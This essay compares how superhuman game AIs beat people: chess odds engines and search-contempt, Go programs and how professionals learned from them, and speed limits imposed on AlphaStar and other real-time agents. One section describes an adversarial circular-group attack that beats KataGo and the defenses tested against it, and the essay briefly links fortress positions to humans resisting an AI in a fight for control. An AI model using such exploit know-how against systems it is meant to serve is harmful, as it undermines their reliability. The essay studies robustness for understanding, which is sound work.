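These results exceed a prediction in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* The essay rated AlphaZero at about 3500 and subtracted around 2,000 points for a missing queen, so AlphaZero without a queen would play like someone rated 1500, and any grandmaster should crush it. By December 2025, a person needed a rating of roughly 2400, close to international master strength, just to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. The prediction was reasonable for engines of the time. Joshi (2025) writes in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds.

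### What more time does for people

Much of Leela's success at knight odds depends on short time limits. Benjamin, the former Deep Blue consultant, had an hour per game and won his match, although a commenter in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* thought Leela came close enough to make beating a grandmaster under these conditions a realistic goal. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman estimated that Nakamura would have been about even with Leela at knight odds if he had had ten minutes instead of three. A reader calculated that the extra time alone would then have made Nakamura 338 Elo points stronger, and found that hard to believe.

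The rook-odds games suggest that time can make a difference of that size. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but 2321 in Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes each and it still played at blitz speed. The gap of about 600 points may be slightly too large, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

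Giving people more time is a mild handicap test, and by that test execution under time pressure accounts for a large part of Leela's advantage, but not all of it. Even with 90 minutes, players who were a rook ahead won only 5 of 31 games. The Leela Chess Zero team also compared the humans' moves with Stockfish's, using Lichess's accuracy score. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The winners' scores partly reflect the positions they reached, though, because several of them simplified the game, and simple positions are easier to play accurately.

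### Do the odds programs play the best moves?

When Leela starts without its queen, every move loses against perfect play. No move can then be a blunder by Anderson and colleagues' definition, which is why they left lost positions out of their data. An odds program has to look for moves that people are likely to answer badly, rather than assume the best replies as an ordinary engine does.

To teach Leela to do this, its developers first added a setting called *contempt*, which specifies how much stronger the program is than its opponent. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) suggested a difference of 250 Elo points for knight odds. The developers then trained new networks on games against programs that imitate people. Each network learned to play one color as the side giving odds and the other as a human would. A developer explains in the discussion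 *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this lets the search look for moves that people tend to miss.

Joshi supplied the third step, *search-contempt*. Normally, the longer Leela studies a position, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best reply. Joshi's version stops updating its view of the opponent after a fixed number of visits, N. From then on, it picks each reply a with probability

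P(a) = N(a) / N

where N(a) is how often it had tried that reply by then. Suppose that N is 5, and the search has tried the correct defense three times and a natural mistake twice. However much longer it searches, it will go on assuming a 40% chance of the mistake, while it keeps improving its own moves.

Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
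|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra calculation helped the program at first and then made it worse. A deep enough search finds an answer to every trap, so the program stops setting traps and plays the way the strongest engines play ordinary chess, which works poorly without a queen. With search-contempt, extra calculation kept helping.

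This is close to a two-by-two comparison of strategy and execution, with the number of positions searched as a rough measure of execution. Expecting mistakes adds 13 percentage points to the win rate at 100 positions per move and 56 at 20,000. Going from 800 positions to 20,000 lowers the win rate under one strategy and raises it under the other, so the two advantages are not independent, whatever scale is used to measure results. This is some of the clearest evidence for the third view in any game, although it comes from play against a single opponent, not a series of human players. Against people online, search-contempt was worth about 150 Elo points, which would raise a 35% score to about 56%, a smaller jump than the table suggests.

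### Bad moves that work

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, commenting on Navara's match in *GM David Navara* (2024), writes that in odds games finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for instance by sacrificing two pawns when it is already a knight down. It uses its remaining pawns to cramp the opponent's pieces until the extra piece is of no use. In the queen-for-knight games, it often played for closed positions in which the opponent could not see how to make progress without giving material back.

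Kaufman disagreed with a forum user who wrote that Leela plays the "trickiest" move rather than the strongest, and that this would probably fail against other engines. He argued that avoiding even trades makes sense against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his tests against programs trained on human games, the odds programs were far better at playing with odds than normal engines were. He thought they were probably still better against traditional engines, but by less. So some of Leela's strange moves may be good moves for a player who is losing, rather than tricks.

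These games partly support King's view. Leela's moves look bad to experts, and a deeper ordinary search would often reject them, yet they win. But people have long set traps when losing, so the plan is neither new nor hard to understand. Navara understood it well enough to prepare a defense. He played through more than 250 of Leela's games and set himself five rules: to keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. The rules worked against the version he faced. Nine months later, Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost to the specialized network.

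p.b. can point to how the games end. In Jerusalem, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious human error made the game close, and then usually won through further small errors. Its developers have also programmed it to search more positions once it is no longer objectively lost. Part of its search now assumes a competent opponent throughout, to prevent blunders of its own. So Leela gets back into the game with moves that are good only against a fallible opponent, and it wins from there largely by being more accurate. Without its accuracy, the early sacrifices would just lose faster.

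These games also involve knowing how a particular opponent goes wrong, a skill that is easy to miss in discussions of "strategy" and "execution." Hamade and colleagues' team program used this skill too when it set traps for the other team's weak player. An AI without it might calculate better than people and still waste its chances from a losing position, as ordinary engines do at queen odds.

### Positions that beginners judge better

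Engines still misjudge some positions that a beginner can understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress in which White has extra rooks but no way to break through. Black can ignore the rooks and move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish and Leela both misjudge this position. Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

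The essay's author also encountered the problem outside specially built positions, while solving a puzzle with a friend. The author found a line that led to a fortress, but the engine marked their answer wrong. When they played through the engine's recommended line, its evaluation eventually changed to a draw there too.

A reader replied that the flaw would probably not be hard to fix, but that fortresses are too rare for a fix to be worth the added complexity. Every change to Stockfish must pass testing in games between versions, and a version that recognized fortresses might even be slightly weaker overall. The author agreed about fortresses but suspected a deeper problem. Some composed puzzles have solutions a couple of hundred moves long that people can follow because every move is forced, while an engine gets lost in the alternatives.

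People can sometimes draw against an engine by using such closed positions. After Kaufman reported Nakamura's loss at rook odds, a forum user rated about 2080 on Lichess posted three draws against the same program. In each, the user locked the pawns and then moved a knight or the king back and forth between two squares, in one game until move 125. The user was a rook ahead, though, and Leela readily allows repetitions when it is behind. A fortress like this can only draw, and players can rarely build one against a strong engine from an equal start.

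The essay concludes that an AI could likewise win a fight for control of the future while still failing at things people find easy. Chess supports that possibility. Stockfish beats everyone even though people understand some positions better than it does, because those positions hardly ever decide a game. Whether the same would be true in a conflict depends on how often people could force the AI into its equivalent of a fortress, and on whether a draw would be enough to save them.

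## Go: what the move records show

In chess, programs overtook people while still using mostly human ideas about the game. In Go, the top professionals stayed ahead until March 2016, when they lost their lead to programs that had learned to evaluate positions for themselves. Researchers have since scored millions of professional moves from before and after that date.

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying the last empty point next to it.

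### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, a world champion, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn from a very young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Players were so shocked that they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) puts the estimated chance that a professional would have chosen the move at about one in ten thousand.

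AlphaGo's developers could not explain the move either. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the coworker narrating the match was taken aback and paused, and that the group then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

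Move 37 looked bad to experts because they had a rule against it, but Silver said that players now consider it reasonable, and he admired the pattern it made in the middle of the board. So the move fit King's prediction when AlphaGo played it, and by the end of the game it also fit p.b.'s remark about beautiful play. How much it contributed to the result is less clear. Neither Silver nor Hassabis, who both worked on AlphaGo, compares the move with what a professional would have played instead.

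Go players have spent centuries refining *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered all the usual joseki during its 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Professionals now study and play the replacements.

A program that knew only the rules rediscovered human joseki (standard corner sequences), which suggests that human players had been mostly right. The program also replaced some joseki, which shows that there were still improvements to find. But a program will drop a sequence for one that is only slightly better, so we can't judge how much worse the human versions were from the number it replaced.

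### Two readings of the match

Yudkowsky wrote a commentary after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. Professionals who had analyzed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well until the games turned against him. Yudkowsky suspected they had misread the board.

On one reading, AlphaGo played moves whose strength people could not see in advance, and sometimes could not see even afterwards. Yudkowsky took this as a small example of strong cognitive uncontainability.

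He also suggested that the games had no turning point. Lee's chances might have been falling slowly from early on, as he made slightly imperfect moves that people thought kept the game even. AlphaGo would not have needed to build a visible lead, since it played only to secure a win, even by half a point.

The two readings are compatible, and Yudkowsky held both. p.b. could accept the slow decline, because a player who wins that way does so by making fewer and smaller mistakes. But a tennis player who hits the ball into the net knows it immediately. If Yudkowsky was right, Lee's mistakes looked like good moves even to the professionals who studied them later, so he would have needed better judgment, not just more care, to avoid them.

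Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange moves. Yudkowsky added that the games might have looked even because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method, not because of superior play. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid. He expected to know more in a few years, when stronger programs could analyze the games.

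### What professionals learned

With stronger programs, researchers can measure how much each human move costs. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, defined the *Human-AI Gap* for a move as

Δ = V(program's choice) − V(player's choice)

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. They used the program Leela Zero to calculate the gap for 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. The average move cost 3.5 percentage points and the median move 1.7.

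Each player makes about 108 moves in a game, so the average losses add up to far more than 100 percentage points. This is possible only because the opponent's mistakes keep restoring the player's chances of winning. Against a much stronger program, whose mistakes would restore very little, the same moves that keep a game between two professionals close could produce the slow decline that Yudkowsky described.

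*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game. After 2016, this move suddenly began to come earlier, even though it should come later as the record of old games grows.

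Professionals' novel moves also became better. The study's index of decision quality compares the win rates of the player's move and the program's choice. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

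Players might simply have memorized what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, which come after 99% of games have left all known sequences, and found an improvement there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorized sequence would be useless, and those replies had also improved.

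So professionals seem to have learned ideas they could apply in new positions. Memory may still have helped more than these tests suggest, because a player who half remembers the program's move may choose one that is nearly as good.

### When and where they learned it

Professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months of the match, according to *Language Has Two Parameters*, and in April 2017 Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that players of all levels were testing new ideas. Yet Shin and colleagues (2020) found that the Human-AI Gap barely shrank in this period and fell markedly only after October 2017, when the developers of Leela Zero released it to the public. AlphaGo's published games showed players only what it had done, whereas Leela Zero let them try any move in any position, see how the program would respond and watch its estimate of the winning chances change.

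Access to the new programs is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the year and a half players had to absorb AlphaGo's games. Some professionals were doing military service when the programs appeared and could not train with them, and their play did not improve.

The result of a copying test therefore depends on what people can copy. A test that ended in September 2017 would have suggested that AlphaGo's ideas hardly mattered. Players had seen the unusual moves by then, but they apparently didn't yet know when those moves worked.

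The gap closed mostly in the first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues saw no clear change between moves 51 and 140, although players had the most to gain in the middle of the game, where the gap was largest. They suggest that early positions are easier to learn from because the stones have little effect on one another. In the middle of the game, groups fight for survival across the board, and games differ so much that general lessons are hard to find. Their data end in March 2020, though, so they cover less than two and a half years of training with the new programs.

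### Counting errors

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2026 and compared professionals with programs directly. It used 200 professional games played since 2016 and 200 games from computer Go tournaments. KataGo scored every position by searching it 1,000 times, and a move counted as an error if it lost more than 3 points.

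| Share of moves that were errors | Engines | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Contested positions only | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Cerioli and colleagues found that engines made fewer than half as many errors as professionals while both sides still had between a 10% and a 90% chance of winning. Over whole games, engines made four times as many errors as people, and the paper gives two reasons for this. An engine that is sure to win will give up points to keep the position simple, because it plays to win, regardless of the margin. An engine that is sure to lose often plays on with hopeless invasions when a professional would have resigned.

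The engines were more accurate than the professionals but well short of flawless. If the error rates stayed constant, a player who made 75 moves in contested positions would make about 1.6 errors at the engines' rate and 3.3 at the professionals' rate. If errors were also independent, an engine would play all 75 moves without an error about 20% of the time, and a professional about 3% of the time.

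The professionals' error rate, however, varied widely over the game. They made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, counting both players' moves. Their rate rose to between 5% and 10% from move 80 to move 150, and approached 15% from move 170 to move 190. The engines' rate stayed low throughout. Each player makes about 35 of the moves between 80 and 150, so a professional would make roughly two to four errors in that stretch alone. In a game that stays close until the end, a professional would probably make more than the 3.3 errors that the constant rate implies.

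This late rise does not necessarily contradict the 2020 study, in which the Human-AI Gap shrank toward the end of the game, because the two studies measure different things. The 2020 study measured changes in the chances of winning. Many games are practically decided by move 170, so even a bad move after that hardly changes those chances. Cerioli and colleagues counted points and kept only the games that were still close.

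### How far to trust the comparison

The engines in this comparison ranged from amateur level to far beyond any professional, so 2.1% is an average for a mixed group, and the best engines presumably do better. Their games were also often lopsided. In half of them, the final lead was more than 70 points, compared with about 12 points for the professionals.

Lopsided games stop being contested early, so the engines' error rate comes disproportionately from the opening, when professionals also make few errors. If the engines did err at a steady 2%, they did worse than professionals in the opening, and their whole advantage came later. But few of their games were still contested by then, so the later figures are less certain.

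The engines played other engines and the professionals played other people, so the two groups faced different problems. Using KataGo as the judge may also have favored the engines. KataGo wasn't a competitor, but many of the engines combine a neural network with search as it does, and they may make similar evaluations, including the same mistakes.

### A style that is harder to play

The same study suggests that professionals have copied more than opening moves. Cerioli and colleagues measured *strategic tension*, or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They added a stone at a random point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They gave two groups or contested areas a stronger link if their forecasts tended to shift together, especially if they were close to each other. The tension is the largest eigenvalue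 of the matrix of these links, which grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked at once.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began rising around 2008, too early for AlphaGo to be the cause, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled just below Leela Zero's level. Beginners produce the most tension, by crowding their stones into local fights, so high tension isn't in itself a sign of strength. But among professionals, the rise suggests they now leave more of the board unsettled, as programs do.

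A player who leaves several fights unsettled has more to calculate. Cerioli and colleagues tentatively conclude that professionals have learned to play more complex positions but still have more trouble with them than engines do. This fits the view that some plans suit only a precise player. People have adopted part of the programs' style without the accuracy that makes it safe, and they make most of their errors after the opening, when the complications have built up.

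To confirm that the new style causes more errors, someone would have to show that professionals made fewer when they played in the older, simpler style, but Cerioli and colleagues counted errors only in games since 2016. Even if the new style does cause more errors, it may be worth adopting, provided that players gain more from it than they lose through them.

### How much of the gap remains

Professionals have been able to train with superhuman programs for about nine years. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, they replay KataGo's recommended moves every day to practice. Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the engine 37.5% of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5%. He has said that his rise to first place coincided with a big improvement in KataGo around 2020. As in chess,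 a high match rate may partly reflect easy positions, and a move that doesn't match may be almost as good.

Most games between professionals and current programs are casual, with a minute per move, as Lantz points out in *go lives*. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in a serious match, according to 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*. But he had a two-stone handicap, meaning he started with two stones already on the board. He also had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

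Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the best human player lost one of them despite years of training with the program, far more time and a two-stone start. In 2016 Yudkowsky speculated that AlphaGo might be able to give Lee one stone. Human players have closed much of the gap in the opening by copying the program, but a large gap remains overall.

Ideas are easiest to copy in the opening, so copying the programs' openings doesn't mean that people have learned the programs' strategy as a whole or that the rest of the gap is execution. The programs' middle-game moves may reflect equally good ideas that nobody has managed to put into a form people can learn.

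### Precision or better judgment?

As in chess, an error count cannot settle whether a superhuman AI would win by execution or by strategy, because it doesn't show what caused the errors. A professional can lose 4 points by attacking the right group but miscounting the captures, or by calculating perfectly but attacking the wrong group.

The 3-point threshold also misses the slow decline Yudkowsky had in mind. A player who lost half a point on each of 75 moves would fall 37.5 points behind without making an error by Cerioli and colleagues' definition.

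The suggested causes of the late errors are complexity, fatigue and the short time limits that apply once players have used up their main thinking time. Fatigue and time pressure are clearly problems of execution. If they were the main causes, professionals with more time and rest should make far fewer late errors, but nobody has yet tested this on these games. Researchers could also ask players to state their goal before each move and check whether their errors came from choosing the wrong goal or from failing to reach the right one.

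When KataGo plays its network's first choice without searching ahead, it is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe, according to Wang and colleagues. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a later version becomes superhuman with a search of only 64 positions per move. A professional with hours to think can probably examine that many. KataGo's advantage over people therefore can't come mainly from calculating more, as Deep Blue's did in chess. It must be better at judging positions or at choosing which ones to examine.

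That counts against explaining superhuman Go by calculation alone. But better judgment does not have to produce unusual plans. KataGo and a professional may both choose to attack the same group, and the only difference may be that KataGo estimates the attack's value more accurately.

### The circular attack

KataGo's judgment also has a serious flaw. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against it, which first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After a simple rule stopped that trick, they trained a new opponent against the corrected program, which learned to exploit circular groups.

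The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates such rings as almost impossible to capture. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Searching further ahead helps little. The attacker won every game when KataGo did not search, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

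The attacker loses even to human amateurs, but its plan is easy to copy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and then beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

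This is one of the best examples in any game of a strange plan beating superior execution. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and training with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before. Like King's mayonnaise cult, the plan had always been within people's ability, but hardly anyone would have thought it worth trying. Unlike Libratus's overbets in poker, it worked almost as well when humans carried it out.

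The plan also targets one kind of opponent. The attacker learned it by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It is a poor way to play against a person who can see that the ring is in danger.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with circular groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defense and two of their own by training new attackers against them. In one of their defenses, the program and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the old type had caused the problem by concentrating on small areas of the board.

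| Defense | Positions the defender searched per move | New circular attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defenders in the table played at or above the level of top professionals. The defenses made attacks harder. A separate attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another attacker found a trick that didn't involve rings. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not capture back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

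Since the new network design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. Self-play also left blind spots in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four program. Once the defender had practiced against a particular attack, defending against it took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending.

People find the different circular attacks similar and about equally easy to stop, and an amateur can explain the defense to a novice. The programs learned to stop the versions they had trained against, but then lost to one with a slightly different shape.

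## Real-time games: what happens when AI is slowed to human speed

Chess and Go players take turns, so a program's speed helps it only by letting it think more before each move. In a real-time game both sides act continuously, and a program can also win by reacting faster, aiming better or giving more orders than a human can. Real-time games allow the most direct handicap tests because researchers can remove these advantages one at a time and see whether the program still wins.

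Most of these tests took place between 2017 and 2019, with programs much smaller than today's. The tests help show which advantages mattered, but not how well a current system would play.

### Quake III with human aim

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home, and players can "tag" opponents by shooting them. Every game used a new, randomly generated map. The agents saw the same screen as a human player, yet in five minutes a pair of them captured on average 16 more flags than a pair of experienced humans.

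The agents had faster reactions and better aim. They took 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for the humans. They hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for the humans. The humans were better at long range because they saw the game in more detail and had finer control.

Jaderberg and colleagues then lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often, but still more often than the humans did, so better aim was only part of their advantage. The drop in wins may exaggerate how much aim mattered, because the agents had learned which fights to pick when they could still shoot well. They also kept their faster reactions, so the test doesn't show that the rest of their advantage was strategy.

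The agents mostly used strategies that people also use, such as defending their own base or waiting in the opponent's base for the flag to reappear. Knowing what the agents did was not enough to beat them. Two professional game testers practiced against the same pair of agents for 12 hours, talking to each other as they played, and still won only a quarter of their games.

### Fighting games and action delay

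Fighting games depend even more on reactions. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, players try to knock each other off a platform. For *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent by self-play and took it to two major tournaments. It chose an action every 33 ms. Against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th, it scored 65 knockouts and was knocked out 36 times, finishing ahead of each of them.

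The agent played like an expert human, though a repetitive one, and it had learned only one character and one stage. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspected that it had never encountered such odd behavior while practicing against old copies of itself.

The next year, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, took away the agent's fast reactions by adding an *action delay*, a pause between each decision and its effect in the game. They considered 200 ms the shortest delay plausible for a human; an average person takes about 250 ms to react to something they see.

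A delay does more than make an agent late. It also has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when that action takes effect. In principle, the agent has all the information it needs if it remembers the actions it has already chosen but not yet carried out. But with 54 possible actions and six of them waiting, every visible situation has 54⁶, or about 25 billion, versions. Firoiu and colleagues therefore trained a model P to predict what each waiting action would do:

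s_(i+1) = P(s_i, a_i)

The calculation starts from s₀, the last situation the agent saw, and applies the waiting actions a₀, a₁ and so on in order. This gives an estimate of the situation in which the new action will take effect, and the agent chooses its action for that situation.

They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

| Action delay | Agent predicts the delayed situation | Wins | Losses |
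|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | no | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | yes | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | yes | 2 | 5 |

The agents faced only one opponent and played few games, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the contrast with 2017 suggests that much of the first agent's advantage came from fast reactions. The slower agents became competitive again by better predicting attacks they could no longer react to in time, as people do when they return a tennis serve.

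A delay can also change which plan works best. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used a simple fighting game without combos, the long chains of attacks that follow a successful hit. They describe a combo as largely a contest of execution. Without combos, players compete on position and timing, and every option loses to some other option, as in rock-paper-scissors. With no delay, their agents collapsed into what they call degenerate, purely reactive play. As the delay grew, the agents could react to fewer attacks and had to predict more of them, until at very long delays their play became almost random.

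McDonald and colleagues compared agents trained with no reaction delay to agents trained with a delay of 12 frames, or 200 ms. The agents without a delay won more often against an opponent that pressed buttons at random, but they did very badly against one that did nothing, because they had learned to wait for an attack they could punish. The delayed agents beat the motionless opponent almost every time. The experiment, published in July 2026, did not include human opponents, so it can't show how much of an advantage over people remains at human speed. But it shows that fast reactions can leave an agent with little reason to learn how to attack.

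### What actions per minute leave out

The longest argument about machine speed was over StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. Players gather resources, build bases and armies, and scout for an opponent whose units are mostly hidden. They call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units in battle *micro*. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Only MaNa was playing the alien race he specialized in.

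StarCraft players measure speed in *actions per minute* (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the matches, reported an average of 277 APM for AlphaStar, compared with 390 and 678 for the human players MaNa and TLO, and an average reaction time of 350 ms for AlphaStar. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

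Average actions per minute (APM) can hide bursts of speed because players don't need to be equally fast throughout a game, and it also counts commands that achieve nothing. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) looks at what the players were doing when they were fastest. In his second game against AlphaStar, MaNa reached 615 APM over five seconds early on, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's peak of 495 APM came in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its commands there needed precise timing.

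Korzekwa then examined 15 other matches between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, where holding down a key can repeat an order many times. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa could not confirm that anyone had exceeded about 450 with useful combat orders alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times, without misplacing a click. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but found the question harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

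### The Stalker armies

AlphaStar's speed also made a different army worth building. AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, mobile units that can teleport a short distance. Players usually counter them with Immortals, which should normally win when both armies are large. AlphaStar still won such battles with Stalkers by moving damaged ones out of danger just before they died and attacking from several directions at once.

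Professionals knew this plan and rightly rejected it because their Stalkers would have died. Like the long plan that only a very accurate player should attempt, it was good only for a player who could execute it as well as AlphaStar did. The matches fit the third view well. They also fit King's prediction that the AI's plan would look bad, although any StarCraft player would have easily understood why it worked.

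DeepMind disagreed that speed had decided the matches. AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around. DeepMind trained a second version that also had to use a camera, and it was almost as strong as the first on an internal ranking. DeepMind took this as evidence that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or a wider view.

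That conclusion was stronger than the evidence supported. The comparison tested the effect of the wider view, but AlphaStar kept its bursts of speed, so they could still have been the cause. The ranking also came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, not against people.

MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game in January 2019. He kept harassing AlphaStar's base with a flying transport, and AlphaStar chased it with units that could not shoot at flying targets, although a single unit of another type could have dealt with it. Korzekwa suggested three possible reasons for the loss: the difficulty of using a camera, the prototype's shorter training, and flaws that earlier versions might have shared. He thought the first two mattered most, partly because agents with similarly short training had lost 94% of their practice games against the ones that beat MaNa. One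 game cannot separate these causes, but it does show that AlphaStar could still lose to a simple plan that a human worked out during play.

### AlphaStar with stricter limits

Later in 2019, DeepMind tested a version with much stricter limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It needed about 110 ms to process what it saw and act. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 ms later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise.

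The limit of 22 actions in five seconds equals 264 actions per minute (APM), but it allowed up to 792 APM over five seconds by the game's count. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of these results, explains that one of the program's actions could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game might count as three actions. In practice, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 260 APM, depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged between about 235 and 315.

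This version played anonymously on the official European server and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. That was an impressive result, but it was not superhuman play. Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's own rating as 6,334. AlphaStar's three ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, one for each race. In their formula, the chance that a player rated r beats one rated r′ is about

Φ((r − r′) / 568)

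where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, AlphaStar would have beaten TLO in about 46% of games with its best race and 19% with its worst. The earlier version had beaten him five times out of five.

Speed may not account for all of the difference, because the new version also had to play all three races, on several maps, against a wide range of opponents, while the earlier one had practiced a single matchup on a single map. TLO had also played those five games with a race he didn't specialize in, although he was a Grandmaster-level player with it. The results show that the AI could play at a professional level under human limits, but they don't show how much the limits weakened it.

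TLO, who had joined the project and helped set the limits, thought the new version's control was excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve. It still made mistakes that good players rarely make. Korzekwa describes recordings of games, apparently played by AlphaStar, in which it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using a plan that was failing.

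### How slower hands changed the plans

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar with different limits on its actions. A stricter limit made it significantly weaker but, to their surprise, a looser limit also made it weaker. They suggest that a faster agent may spend its training perfecting small-scale control of its units instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

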